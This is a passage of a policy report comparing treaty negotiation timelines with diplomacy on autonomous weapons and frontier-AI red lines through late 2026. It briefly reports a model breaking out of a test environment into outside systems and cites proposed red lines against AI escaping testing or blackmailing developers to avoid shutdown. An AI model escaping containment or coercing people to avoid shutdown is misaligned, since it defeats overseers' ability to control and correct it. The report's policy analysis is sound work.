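The decision is not a negotiating mandate in the sense used here, because states have not agreed to draft a binding text. The agenda stage has therefore lasted at least 156 months. If members adopt a protocol in 2028 or later, historians might reasonably date the mandate to November 2026. The 1984 mandate for the Chemical Weapons Convention was also incomplete, because it excluded the final drafting, but the delegates knew they were writing a treaty.

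### Achievement or delay?

Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Thöni said it proved that multilateral diplomacy could still deliver in a divided world. They have a point, since Russia and the United States both accepted a common drafting exercise. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Farge that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

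Campaigners mostly saw the decision as a delay. Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, described it as "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity but took the large majority in favour of negotiations as a strong signal.

Most of the diplomats in Geneva were ready to negotiate at once, but a few governments stopped them. The explanation given by Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, is therefore too general. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," he said. "Diplomats are very slow." Activists say that armed drones that can choose and strike targets have already been used in a few conflicts, though not on a large scale. If so, two more years could matter, because armed forces will be more reluctant to give up a weapon they already rely on.

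### The consensus rule and the subject

Under majority voting, the conference would almost certainly have given the experts a mandate for a protocol. Support was also broad in the General Assembly's disarmament committee three weeks earlier, on 29 October, when 163 states backed a resolution urging the CCW's members to move on to negotiating an instrument. Only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained. The resolution did not insist on a binding text, which may be why more states supported it than supported the protocol in Geneva.

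The rule also influenced the content of the experts' September report. They had to agree on it unanimously, so a ban on unpredictable weapons could drop out of the text despite broad support.

The same rule has not always prevented a ban. In October 1995 the review conference that was failing to prohibit landmines adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons, before any army had used them in war. Armies had relied on landmines for decades, but few seem to have considered blinding lasers essential. Autonomous weapons are more like landmines in this respect, since the leading military powers are developing them and some see them as an advantage they must not lose.

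Supporters of a treaty also have a way around the veto that they have not used. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to Article 8 of the convention, under which any member can propose a new protocol and a majority, at least 65 members, can have the UN convene a conference to negotiate it. Ninety-eight supporters would be more than enough. It is less clear that a majority could then adopt a protocol, because Article 8 requires the "full participation" of all states at the conference when they agree on one, and opponents could claim that this gives them a veto too. States could avoid that dispute by negotiating outside the CCW, as they did on landmines. Some observers and former military officials now recommend preparing to do so.

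They have not done so in thirteen years, which suggests that the rule is only part of the explanation. Many governments want the military powers to be part of the agreement. Japan argued in 2024 that rules on autonomous weapons would be effective only if all the relevant states took part, including those with advanced technology, and it preferred "effective rules" to legally binding ones. Its neighbours Russia and North Korea opposed the October resolution, and China, another neighbour, abstained. A protocol that these three did not join would restrict Japan's weapons but not theirs.

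The consensus rule therefore explains the lack of a negotiating mandate in November 2026 better than it explains the thirteen years of talks as a whole. Abolishing the rule would probably let supporters start negotiating within months, and perhaps reach a treaty soon after. It would not change the interests of the United States or Russia, which could stay out of a treaty as easily as they can now block one.

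## AI risk diplomacy from Bletchley to December 2026

The autonomous weapons talks at least take place under an existing treaty, with a secretariat and a rule for making decisions. Governments have discussed the wider risks of AI mostly at summits that have none of these. Each host chooses the guests and the theme, and the meeting usually ends with a declaration that governments can sign or ignore. The only binding agreement from these years came from the Council of Europe, and it leaves it to individual states to decide on any bans.

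### Bletchley and Seoul

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, could cause serious and even catastrophic harm if people misuse it or developers fail to control it. They promised to identify shared risks, study them together and keep meeting. The declaration is not binding, and its signatories did not promise to limit anything.

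The Bletchley Declaration's main achievement was probably its list of signatories, since American and Chinese officials accepted the same description of the danger. On the second day, a smaller group of mostly Western governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release. Britain and the United States each announced a public institute to do this. The participating countries also commissioned an international scientific report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

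Governments came closest to discussing red lines at the second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would identify thresholds beyond which a frontier model's risks would be severe without mitigation, and they wanted proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. China attended but did not sign. Bennett found that states often worked on technical definitions for years before arms control negotiations began, and the thresholds, though not limits in themselves, could have been the start of such work.

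Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made a more specific promise in Seoul. Each would publish the level of risk it considered intolerable and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This resembles a red line in content, but each company sets its own limit and can change it later, and the promise gives governments no means of enforcing it.

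### Paris, the United Nations and New Delhi

The Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 ended without agreed thresholds. France had widened the agenda to include jobs, energy use and access to AI, so risk was only one subject among several. About sixty countries signed the non-binding final statement, including China and India, the summit's co-chair, but the United States and Britain refused. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government objected for nearly the opposite reason, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

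The United Nations offered a forum that every country belongs to, which the summits lacked. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created, without a vote, two bodies that governments had agreed a year earlier to set up. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. According to Xinhua, Secretary-General António Guterres has described their roles as giving all countries the same evidence and a voice.

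Neither body can make rules. The resolution limits both to non-military AI and calls for the panel's reports to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay were the only countries to vote against.

The fourth summit met in New Delhi later that month. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, this time including both the United States and China. Most of the text concerns spreading the benefits of AI, and the cooperation it describes is voluntary. The United States still opposed international rules, and the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that the country totally rejected global governance of AI.

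### The Council of Europe's treaty

While governments issued declarations at the summits, the Council of Europe wrote a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council's 46 member states negotiated it with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China.

The negotiations ran from April 2022 to March 2024, and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024. An earlier committee had begun studying in autumn 2019 whether a treaty was feasible and what it might contain. Counting from September 2019, the Council needed 56 months to reach a finished text. That is still quick, but the drafters worked within an organisation that already had a large body of human rights law, so they could apply existing rights to a new technology. Drafters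 of a global treaty would not have that advantage.

Parties must ensure that public authorities, and private firms acting on their behalf, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must also assess the risks of AI systems and give people ways to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. Where the context requires it, people must be told that they are dealing with a machine. For other private companies, each government can either apply the treaty's rules or take "other appropriate measures", a compromise that helped to accommodate the United States.

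The exemptions matter more for frontier AI. Governments need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, though they must still respect international law. The treaty does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. A company could therefore train a dangerous model and run it internally for months before the treaty clearly covered it.

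The treaty comes closest to red lines in Article 16, where each party agrees to assess whether to impose a moratorium or ban on uses of AI it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government judges for itself, so two parties could reach opposite conclusions about the same system and both comply. The campaign for red lines wants states to agree on the same limits, including limits on what AI systems themselves may do.

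The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel, Norway and the EU were among the ten that signed on the first day. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in the first half of 2025. The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. It had not met this requirement by the end of 2025, more than nineteen months after its adoption. The Biden administration signed for the United States, but its successor's hostility to international rules makes American ratification unlikely.

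The treaty is therefore weak evidence of how quickly governments could agree on red lines for frontier AI, which would cover some of the activities the Council's negotiators exempted.

### The call of 21 September

Concern about frontier AI returned to the diplomatic agenda in late summer 2026, after several incidents. In July, OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 15 US state attorneys general then demanded that evidence be preserved.

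On 7 September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He called on the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines. He suggested two possible lines, saying that an AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. As a UN official, Türk could not make a proposal on behalf of any government.

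Two weeks later, a group of governments led by Finland and Norway issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which asked for less than Türk had. Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, as did the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan have not signed, although the call remains open to other leaders.

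The signatories said that recent AI systems had circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They want companies to adopt safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also call on UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

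The commitment is only to explore creating an institution, and the text does not use the word "treaty". The thresholds also differ from red lines, because crossing one would lead to a meeting, and governments might or might not then agree to stop a company.

Some press coverage made the call sound stronger than it was. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, writes that it calls for binding international government oversight of frontier models. The closest wording in the call's text is "mandatory", which describes the testing that companies should include in their protocols. The leaders did not ask for a treaty, but the misunderstanding is understandable, since an institution with real powers of verification would probably need one, as the IAEA does.

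### Singapore's suggestion

Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, came closer to proposing a treaty. In a speech to the General Assembly on 26 September, he urged states to consider every option, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He also suggested an institution that could do for AI some of what the IAEA does for nuclear technology and the International Telecommunication Union does for communications networks. Garekar reports that Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also stressed the need for a common international legal framework in his speech.

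Balakrishnan thought it was too late to halt AI development, given the rivalry between the great powers and the money at stake. But he wanted "clear limits on what autonomous systems can do" and mechanisms to intervene when they misbehave. A framework convention could leave those limits for later, as the Vienna Convention did with limits on CFCs. The headline on Garekar's article calls the idea a proposal, which is fair in the sense of a suggestion, but Balakrishnan's speech did not put a draft resolution before the Assembly or give a date for starting negotiations.

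### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China stayed out of the September call but were setting up their own talks. They had held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 under President Joe Biden, and no other followed immediately. They agreed to a new round at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials then discussed AI during trade negotiations in September, and that China's commerce ministry described this as the two sides' first dialogue on the subject under that mechanism.

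When President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House released its account late on 25 September, and Beijing confirmed the agreement the next day. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

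The American and Chinese announcements differed slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council wrote "in November 2026" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The Chinese text calls the technology AI, but the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

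Some have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The comparison is useful because a hotline helps governments manage an emergency without restricting what they build. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

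The November round was supposed to settle some of this. A Chinese source close to the negotiations told 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, that there had been too little time in September to discuss specifics. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists the questions for November. The two sides would first try to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then work out which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side failed to report one. Agreed definitions could also help treaty drafters, as could the thresholds that governments had promised in Seoul.

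### Did the dialogue meet in November?

It is doubtful that the US-China dialogue on AI has held its first meeting. When a reporter asked on 8 October when it would take place, China's foreign ministry referred the question to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still looking ahead to the meeting and expected a dialogue in Shenzhen to cover the sharing of testing methods and a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

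Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during an Asia-Pacific leaders' summit, and discussed AI. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the next round as planned for November and mentioned no session. Neither government seems to have announced one by the end of the month. Unless officials met in private or counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange, they missed the agreement's first deadline.

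Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed at their meeting that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would extend the two countries' 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other uses of force.

However, Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second version would not cover a drone that picks its own target in a minor engagement, the sort of weapon governments were discussing in Geneva that same day. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry reported that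 Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, but it did not describe a specific safety mechanism the leaders had agreed on. It will be hard to say what the two governments have ruled out until they publish a common text.

Washington and Beijing also disagree about where any wider rules should come from. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. China's foreign ministry had said in September that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance and that talks with Washington would run alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A bilateral bargain could still lead to a treaty, as the one between Washington and Moscow in 1966 led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Washington and Moscow were already exchanging treaty drafts by then, whereas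 Washington and Beijing have not yet settled what to put in an incident report.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The Paris Declaration

France hosted another meeting that autumn, and on 9 November leaders of nine countries and nine companies signed a text that the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Five of the countries, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, had already backed the September call. The new supporters were Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone, which brought the number of countries backing at least one of the two texts to 24. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google or Meta.

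The declaration is more practical than its predecessors. The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings, and to create a shared public repository. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to install mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which the Council of Europe's treaty largely exempts. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers.

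Several of these promises are qualified. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On international incident reporting, the signatories only recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, so the legal force would come from domestic law. The signatories named loss of control among the risks they wanted to reduce, but they did not name any capability that developers must not build, and they did not call for treaty negotiations.

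The companies' participation helps governments get the access they need to evaluate frontier models, and two of the leading developers have now promised to support outside evaluators. But companies are unlikely to sign a text that would forbid their next product, so a declaration that needs their consent may be a poor place to set limits on them.

### Bridgetown

The last meeting of the autumn, the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, closed on 23 November. It gave more attention to poorer countries than the earlier safety meetings had. Its outcome document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of computer chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks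 worldwide* (2026). Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

Most UN members do not develop frontier models and may have little reason to put diplomatic effort into a treaty that only sets red lines. Investment in computing power could give them a reason to take part. The Multilateral Fund addressed a similar problem in the ozone treaty.

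At the close of this summit, Guterres asked states to develop a framework within a year. He elaborated in the Security Council the next day, saying that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and the necessary safeguards, with credible and independent oversight. In the same speech he asked for a "legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons, but for frontier AI he asked only for a "multilateral framework", which could be a treaty, a set of standards or a political agreement.

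The one-year deadline is also weak because Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, which leaves his successor to persuade governments to meet it. The Secretary-General cannot give states a mandate to negotiate. A General Assembly resolution could, but nobody in Bridgetown announced one.

### Who has joined what

| Text | United States | China | Main commitment | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
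| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Yes | Yes | Study risks together and keep meeting | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | Yes | No | Propose thresholds for severe risk | No |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Signed | No | Protect human rights when using AI | Yes, for its parties once in force |
| Paris summit statement (2025) | No | Yes | Make AI inclusive and sustainable | No |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Yes | Yes | Cooperate voluntarily on access and benefits | No |
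| Call for Control (September 2026) | No | No | Explore an international institution | No |
| US–China dialogue (September 2026) | Yes | Yes | Discuss risks and report incidents | No |
| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | No | No | Share evaluations and develop common standards | No |

The only texts that both the United States and China have accepted so far call for talks, study or voluntary cooperation. Each of the more demanding texts is missing at least one of the two countries. The incident channel might become an exception if the two governments agree on firm reporting duties.

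### Thirty-seven months in the agenda stage

Bletchley is the natural starting point for the agenda stage because it was the first summit that governments devoted to the risks of frontier AI. As of 5 December 2026, 37 months after the summit opened on 1 November 2023, governments have not adopted a negotiating mandate for red lines. The negotiation stage has therefore not started, and the agenda stage will last at least 37 months.

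Other starting dates are possible. Starting from the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, would add about three months. A stricter count would start when a government first suggested a treaty, as Ireland did for nuclear weapons in 1958. If Balakrishnan's September speech qualifies, the stage is only ten weeks old. But he mentioned the convention as one option to explore, whereas Ireland had submitted a draft resolution, and starting in September would leave out nearly three years in which governments were already meeting about the same dangers.

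Governments did not move steadily towards a mandate in those years. The ministers in Seoul promised work on thresholds that might have led to one, but the next two summits turned to other subjects. Then, in the nine weeks between 21 September and 23 November 2026, governments called for exploring an international institution, raised the idea of a framework convention, set up a channel between the two leading AI powers and agreed to share evaluations. Much of the useful activity is very recent, and it followed incidents that had alarmed governments.

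The agenda stage for red lines would end if the General Assembly, or a group of willing states, formally decided to start drafting a binding text on them. A mandate for a framework convention would be harder to classify. The 1981 ozone mandate covered only a framework, but it counts because limits on CFCs soon entered the same talks. A mandate for an AI convention should count too if it included limits on AI systems, or at least a date for negotiating them. If it covered only principles and institutions, the agenda stage would continue.

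## How the durations compare, stage by stage

Governments took two to 24 years to get from a first formal step to a finished text on each of the four treaties. The two AI processes have no negotiating mandate yet, so the table gives only a minimum for each. Durations in the table are in months, and unfinished cases are counted to early December 2026.

| Case | Agenda | Negotiation | Ratification | How states decided | Verification | Leading powers |
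|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 85 | 31 | 21 | Superpower drafts, then a General Assembly vote | Inspectors check non-nuclear states' civilian material | US, Soviet Union and UK at the start; France and China in 1992 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 188 | 101 | 56 | Consensus | Inspectors, including at short notice | US, Russia and China all joined |
| Montreal Protocol | 48 | 76 | 16 | Compromise between the main camps; two-thirds votes on later adjustments | States report their own data | US and EEC at the start; China and India in 1991–92 |
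| Landmine treaty | 15 | 9 | 17 | Two-thirds vote if consensus failed | States report on themselves; fact-finding missions possible | US, Russia and China stayed out |
| Autonomous weapons | At least 156 | Not begun | – | Consensus | None agreed | All take part in the talks; US and Russia oppose a binding text |
| AI red lines | At least 37 | Not begun | – | No common rule; each government chooses what to sign | None agreed | No binding limits to accept yet |

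### Where the time went

For three of the treaties, the agenda stage took up most of the time before adoption: nearly three-quarters for nuclear weapons, about two-thirds for chemical weapons and a little over 60 per cent for landmines. For ozone it took up about 40 per cent, or about three-quarters if the mandate is dated from the 1985 Vienna resolution rather than from 1981.

Once governments agreed to write the actual limits, they usually finished within three years. They took 31 months on nuclear weapons, 30 on ozone (counting from 1985) and nine on landmines. Chemical weapons were the exception, at more than eight years. After the Soviet Union accepted short-notice inspections, negotiators still took another 61 months to finish, about twice as long as the entire Non-Proliferation Treaty negotiation.

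This pattern comes partly from how one picks the dates. If several resolutions could count as the mandate, one naturally picks the one that led to serious drafting, which makes the negotiation look short. The total time from first step to finished text doesn't depend on that choice. It was 116 months for nuclear weapons, 289 for chemical weapons, 124 for ozone and 24 for landmines.

### Consensus, inspectors and absent powers

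The two longest agenda stages were both in talks that worked by consensus. Consensus gives each government a reason to hold out, since the others cannot go ahead without it. Under majority voting, a government that holds out risks the others adopting a text without its preferred terms.

The landmine case is the best evidence of the six that the rule matters, and Wan and colleagues cite cluster munitions as another example. In 2007, states frustrated by vetoes in the CCW started separate talks. They agreed on the goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaigners. By Wan and colleagues' count, 111 states signed the resulting convention, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

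However, governments tend to keep the consensus rule when they want the great powers to take part, often on the subjects that are hardest to agree on. A veto can also hide how many governments object. Russia did much of the open blocking in Geneva in November 2026, but two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Israel and the United States had also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

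The effect of inspections is harder to see in the table. Wan and colleagues sort arms control agreements into four levels of oversight. At the top level, an independent body can confirm what states declare. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, states can only raise concerns with each other, and at the fourth there is no oversight. The nuclear and chemical treaties belong at the top level, and the ozone and landmine treaties roughly at the second. Yet governments finished the Non-Proliferation Treaty slightly faster than the Montreal Protocol, partly because they left most inspection details until later.

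The chemical weapons negotiators wanted an unusual combination of detailed inspection rules in the treaty itself and acceptance by every country. In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) scored the verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, giving most weight to the number of checks and the depth of inspectors' access. The three highest scores, between 54 and 59, went to nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow. The Biological Weapons Convention scored about 19. Miars and colleagues conclude that treaties among many countries have weaker verification even when the weapons are equally dangerous, because two rivals of similar strength have the same reason to demand strict checks and the same ability to insist on them. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, but the result is consistent with the long argument over chemical inspections.

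Only the landmine treaty went ahead without the United States, Russia and China, and it was by far the fastest. One case cannot show how much time their absence saved, because the organisers also allowed voting and did not set up an inspectorate.

### Why governments hold out

Governments can delay an agreement even when all of them want one. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) divides cooperation between states into two problems. States first have to choose among many possible treaties, which they rank differently even though they may all prefer any of them to no treaty. Then they have to keep each other from cheating.

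Earlier theorists, who concentrated on cheating, argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats today can expect the others to retaliate later. Fearon agrees that a long relationship makes a treaty easier to enforce, but argues that it also makes the treaty harder to negotiate. A government that wins better terms will benefit from them for longer, so it has more reason to hold out for them.

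Suppose, for example, that an agreement would be worth 10 a year to a government, and slightly better terms would be worth 11. If the government holds out for a year, it loses 10. Over a five-year agreement, the better terms would add only 5 in total, so waiting is a bad idea. Over thirty years they would add 30, which makes waiting worthwhile if the other side gives in. But the other side can make the same calculation, and neither knows the least the other would accept, so both may bluff and wait.

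This behaviour is common in the histories of the four treaties. France and the United States each tried to keep a reserve of chemical weapons. In the nuclear talks, West Germany and Italy won a conference to be held 25 years after the treaty took effect, which in Fearon's terms limited their commitment. The Montreal Protocol's regular reviews may have helped in a similar way, because governments that wanted deeper cuts could accept 50 per cent in 1987 and try again a few years later.

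But Fearon's model assumes that some deal is acceptable to every party. Before 1987 there was apparently no such deal on chemical weapons inspections, so waiting could not produce a treaty until one side changed its mind. Outsiders struggle to tell hard bargaining from real unwillingness, because a government holding out for better terms has reason to pretend it would be happy without a deal.

### What larger samples show

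Four treaties are too few to establish a rule, but researchers have timed negotiations in much larger samples. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, tested Fearon's idea on a random sample of agreements from different fields. Bargaining took twice as long for agreements without an end date as for those that had one or were otherwise short-term.

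That is a large difference, and Fearon's model predicts it. But it doesn't prove that adding an end date would halve the length of a given negotiation, since governments may put end dates in agreements that would have been easy to negotiate anyway. The pattern also doesn't hold in every case. Governments negotiated the landmine treaty in nine months, though it has no end date. Bearce and colleagues stress that negotiators who use an end date to save time may get a less durable agreement.

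Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, examined 168 agreements and found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, negotiations took longer on security but less time on other subjects. Perhaps governments let an organisation make the first proposal on security mainly when few of them are eager to negotiate, though that is only a guess. The data seem to come from a collection of 170 agreements that Gilligan and Simonelli (2006) introduced in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* because so little systematic information existed about how states negotiate.

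Average durations are easier to find for trade. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They counted from the announcement that talks would begin to the announcement of a deal, and got an average of 28 months. To find out what made some talks longer, they used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method for analysing the time until something happens:

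h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the rate at which talks still going on at time t reach a deal, and h₀(t) is a baseline rate. The x's are features of the talks, such as the number of countries, and each β measures how much a feature raises or lowers the rate. For the logarithm of the number of countries, β is −0.642, so doubling the number of countries multiplies the rate at any given time by 2^−0.642, or about 0.64, a reduction of about 36 per cent.

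Talks between countries from different regions reached a deal at about half the rate of talks within one region. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished faster. Population and existing exports between the partners made no measurable difference.

Moser and Rose also list the global trade rounds. The 1949 round had 13 participants and took four months, while the 1986–94 round had 123 and took 91 months. But rounds with more participants did not always take longer. The 1955–56 round had 26 participants, down from 38 in the previous round, yet took more than twice as long. The later rounds also covered more subjects, so the number of participants alone cannot explain the delay.

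In *Seal the Deal?*, Lechner and Wüthrich (2016) studied 198 trade negotiations since 1990. Governments usually start from the provisions in their earlier agreements. Lechner and Wüthrich found that differences between these provisions affected whether governments started talks, but not how long the talks lasted. If arms control works the same way, governments whose positions are far apart would mostly delay the start of talks rather than negotiate slowly, which would help explain the long agenda stages in the table.

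They also found that democracies finished trade talks faster, but only when a deal did not go far beyond their existing commitments. Once a deal required new commitments on about a fifth or more of their usual provisions, democratic leaders became more reluctant. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* similarly finds that deeper trade agreements take longer to negotiate and to ratify.

Some of these results apply to arms control better than others. Fearon wrote his model for security as well as economics, and suggests that it may explain the early Cold War arms race better than the older theory. Simonelli has a separate result for security agreements, and Bearce and colleagues sampled several fields. Applying the trade studies to arms control requires more caution. Two countries can make a useful trade agreement by themselves, and a country that stays out loses business, whereas a country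 that stays out of an arms treaty keeps its weapons, which may be what it wants.

The 28-month average is close to the time governments spent negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would be a poor benchmark for arms control because it excludes the time before talks were announced. The effect of the number of parties may not apply to arms control either. More than a hundred governments took part in the landmine talks, while the Geneva conference that spent years on chemical weapons had only about forty members. Agreement on the goal and the option of a vote probably mattered more than the number of delegations.

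Moser and Rose's average also covers only talks that produced a signed agreement. *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic ...* (Konken and Lee, 2020) includes talks that failed. It counts 19 failures in 61 US attempts to negotiate a bilateral investment treaty, and 20 in 63 Canadian attempts.

### From signature to entry into force

Three of the four treaties took effect 16 to 21 months after adoption, while the Chemical Weapons Convention took 56. A table by KEI, a non-governmental organisation that works on intellectual property, suggests that the shorter times are ordinary. The 19 treaties in other fields for which it gives full dates took a median of about 22 months and a mean of about 35. The mean is higher because three treaties took between seven and eleven years. Both figures use a corrected date for the landmine treaty's entry into force, which the table puts ten years too late.

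The number of ratifications required is a poor guide to how long a treaty takes to come into force. The UN climate convention needed 50 and took effect in 22 months, while the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights needed 35 and took nine years. Negotiators can also write a waiting period into the text, as they did in the chemical weapons and landmine treaties.

Individual countries are often slower, because a treaty can take effect while many governments are still deciding whether to join. In *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, Korula (1992) found that 30 European countries and the European Community took an average of 4.2 years after an environmental treaty's adoption to become bound by it, based on 61 treaties. The average was 2.5 years for treaties on the atmosphere, including those on ozone, and 5.2 years for those on water pollution. Korula suggests that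 media attention, lobbying and the involvement of scientists sped up the atmospheric treaties.

Countries where more people worried about climate change tended to accept treaties faster, but those where more people worried about local drinking water were slower. The 4.2-year average leaves out the longest delays, because Korula counted only treaties already in force. The Law of the Sea Convention, adopted in 1982, had still not entered into force in June 1992.

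Some governments sign treaties but never ratify them. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues measured this gap during a two-day research sprint in April 2026, using the same Uppsala University database as Wan and colleagues. They cite UN figures showing that 25 signatories of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports, have yet to ratify it, as have 21 signatories of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty but announced in 2019 that it would not join.

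Sánchez García and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the gap and a treaty's number of verification mechanisms, dispute procedures or number of parties. They think domestic politics matters more. In the United States, for instance, two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, and a new administration can abandon a ratification that its predecessor had planned.

Onderco and Vignoli (2025), in *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, found that treaty design affected how long states took to ratify disarmament treaties between 1976 and 2020. States were slower to join treaties with stronger legal obligations, but faster to join those with more precise rules and those that gave more authority to an outside body. Rivalry with another state also slowed ratification, but there was only weak evidence that alliances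 sped it up.

The two studies measure different things, since one looks at how many signatories have not ratified and the other at how long ratification takes. Strong obligations and precise rules could also have opposite effects that cancel out when a treaty combines them, so its overall design may seem to make no difference. The results on verification are fairly close. Sánchez García and colleagues found a slightly smaller gap between signatories and ratifiers where treaties had more checks, though the link was weak, and Onderco and Vignoli found faster ratification where an outside body had more authority. So even if inspections are hard to negotiate, they may not make governments slower to ratify, perhaps because a government is more willing to give up a weapon if someone checks that its rivals have done the same.

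## Whether three years without a treaty is normal

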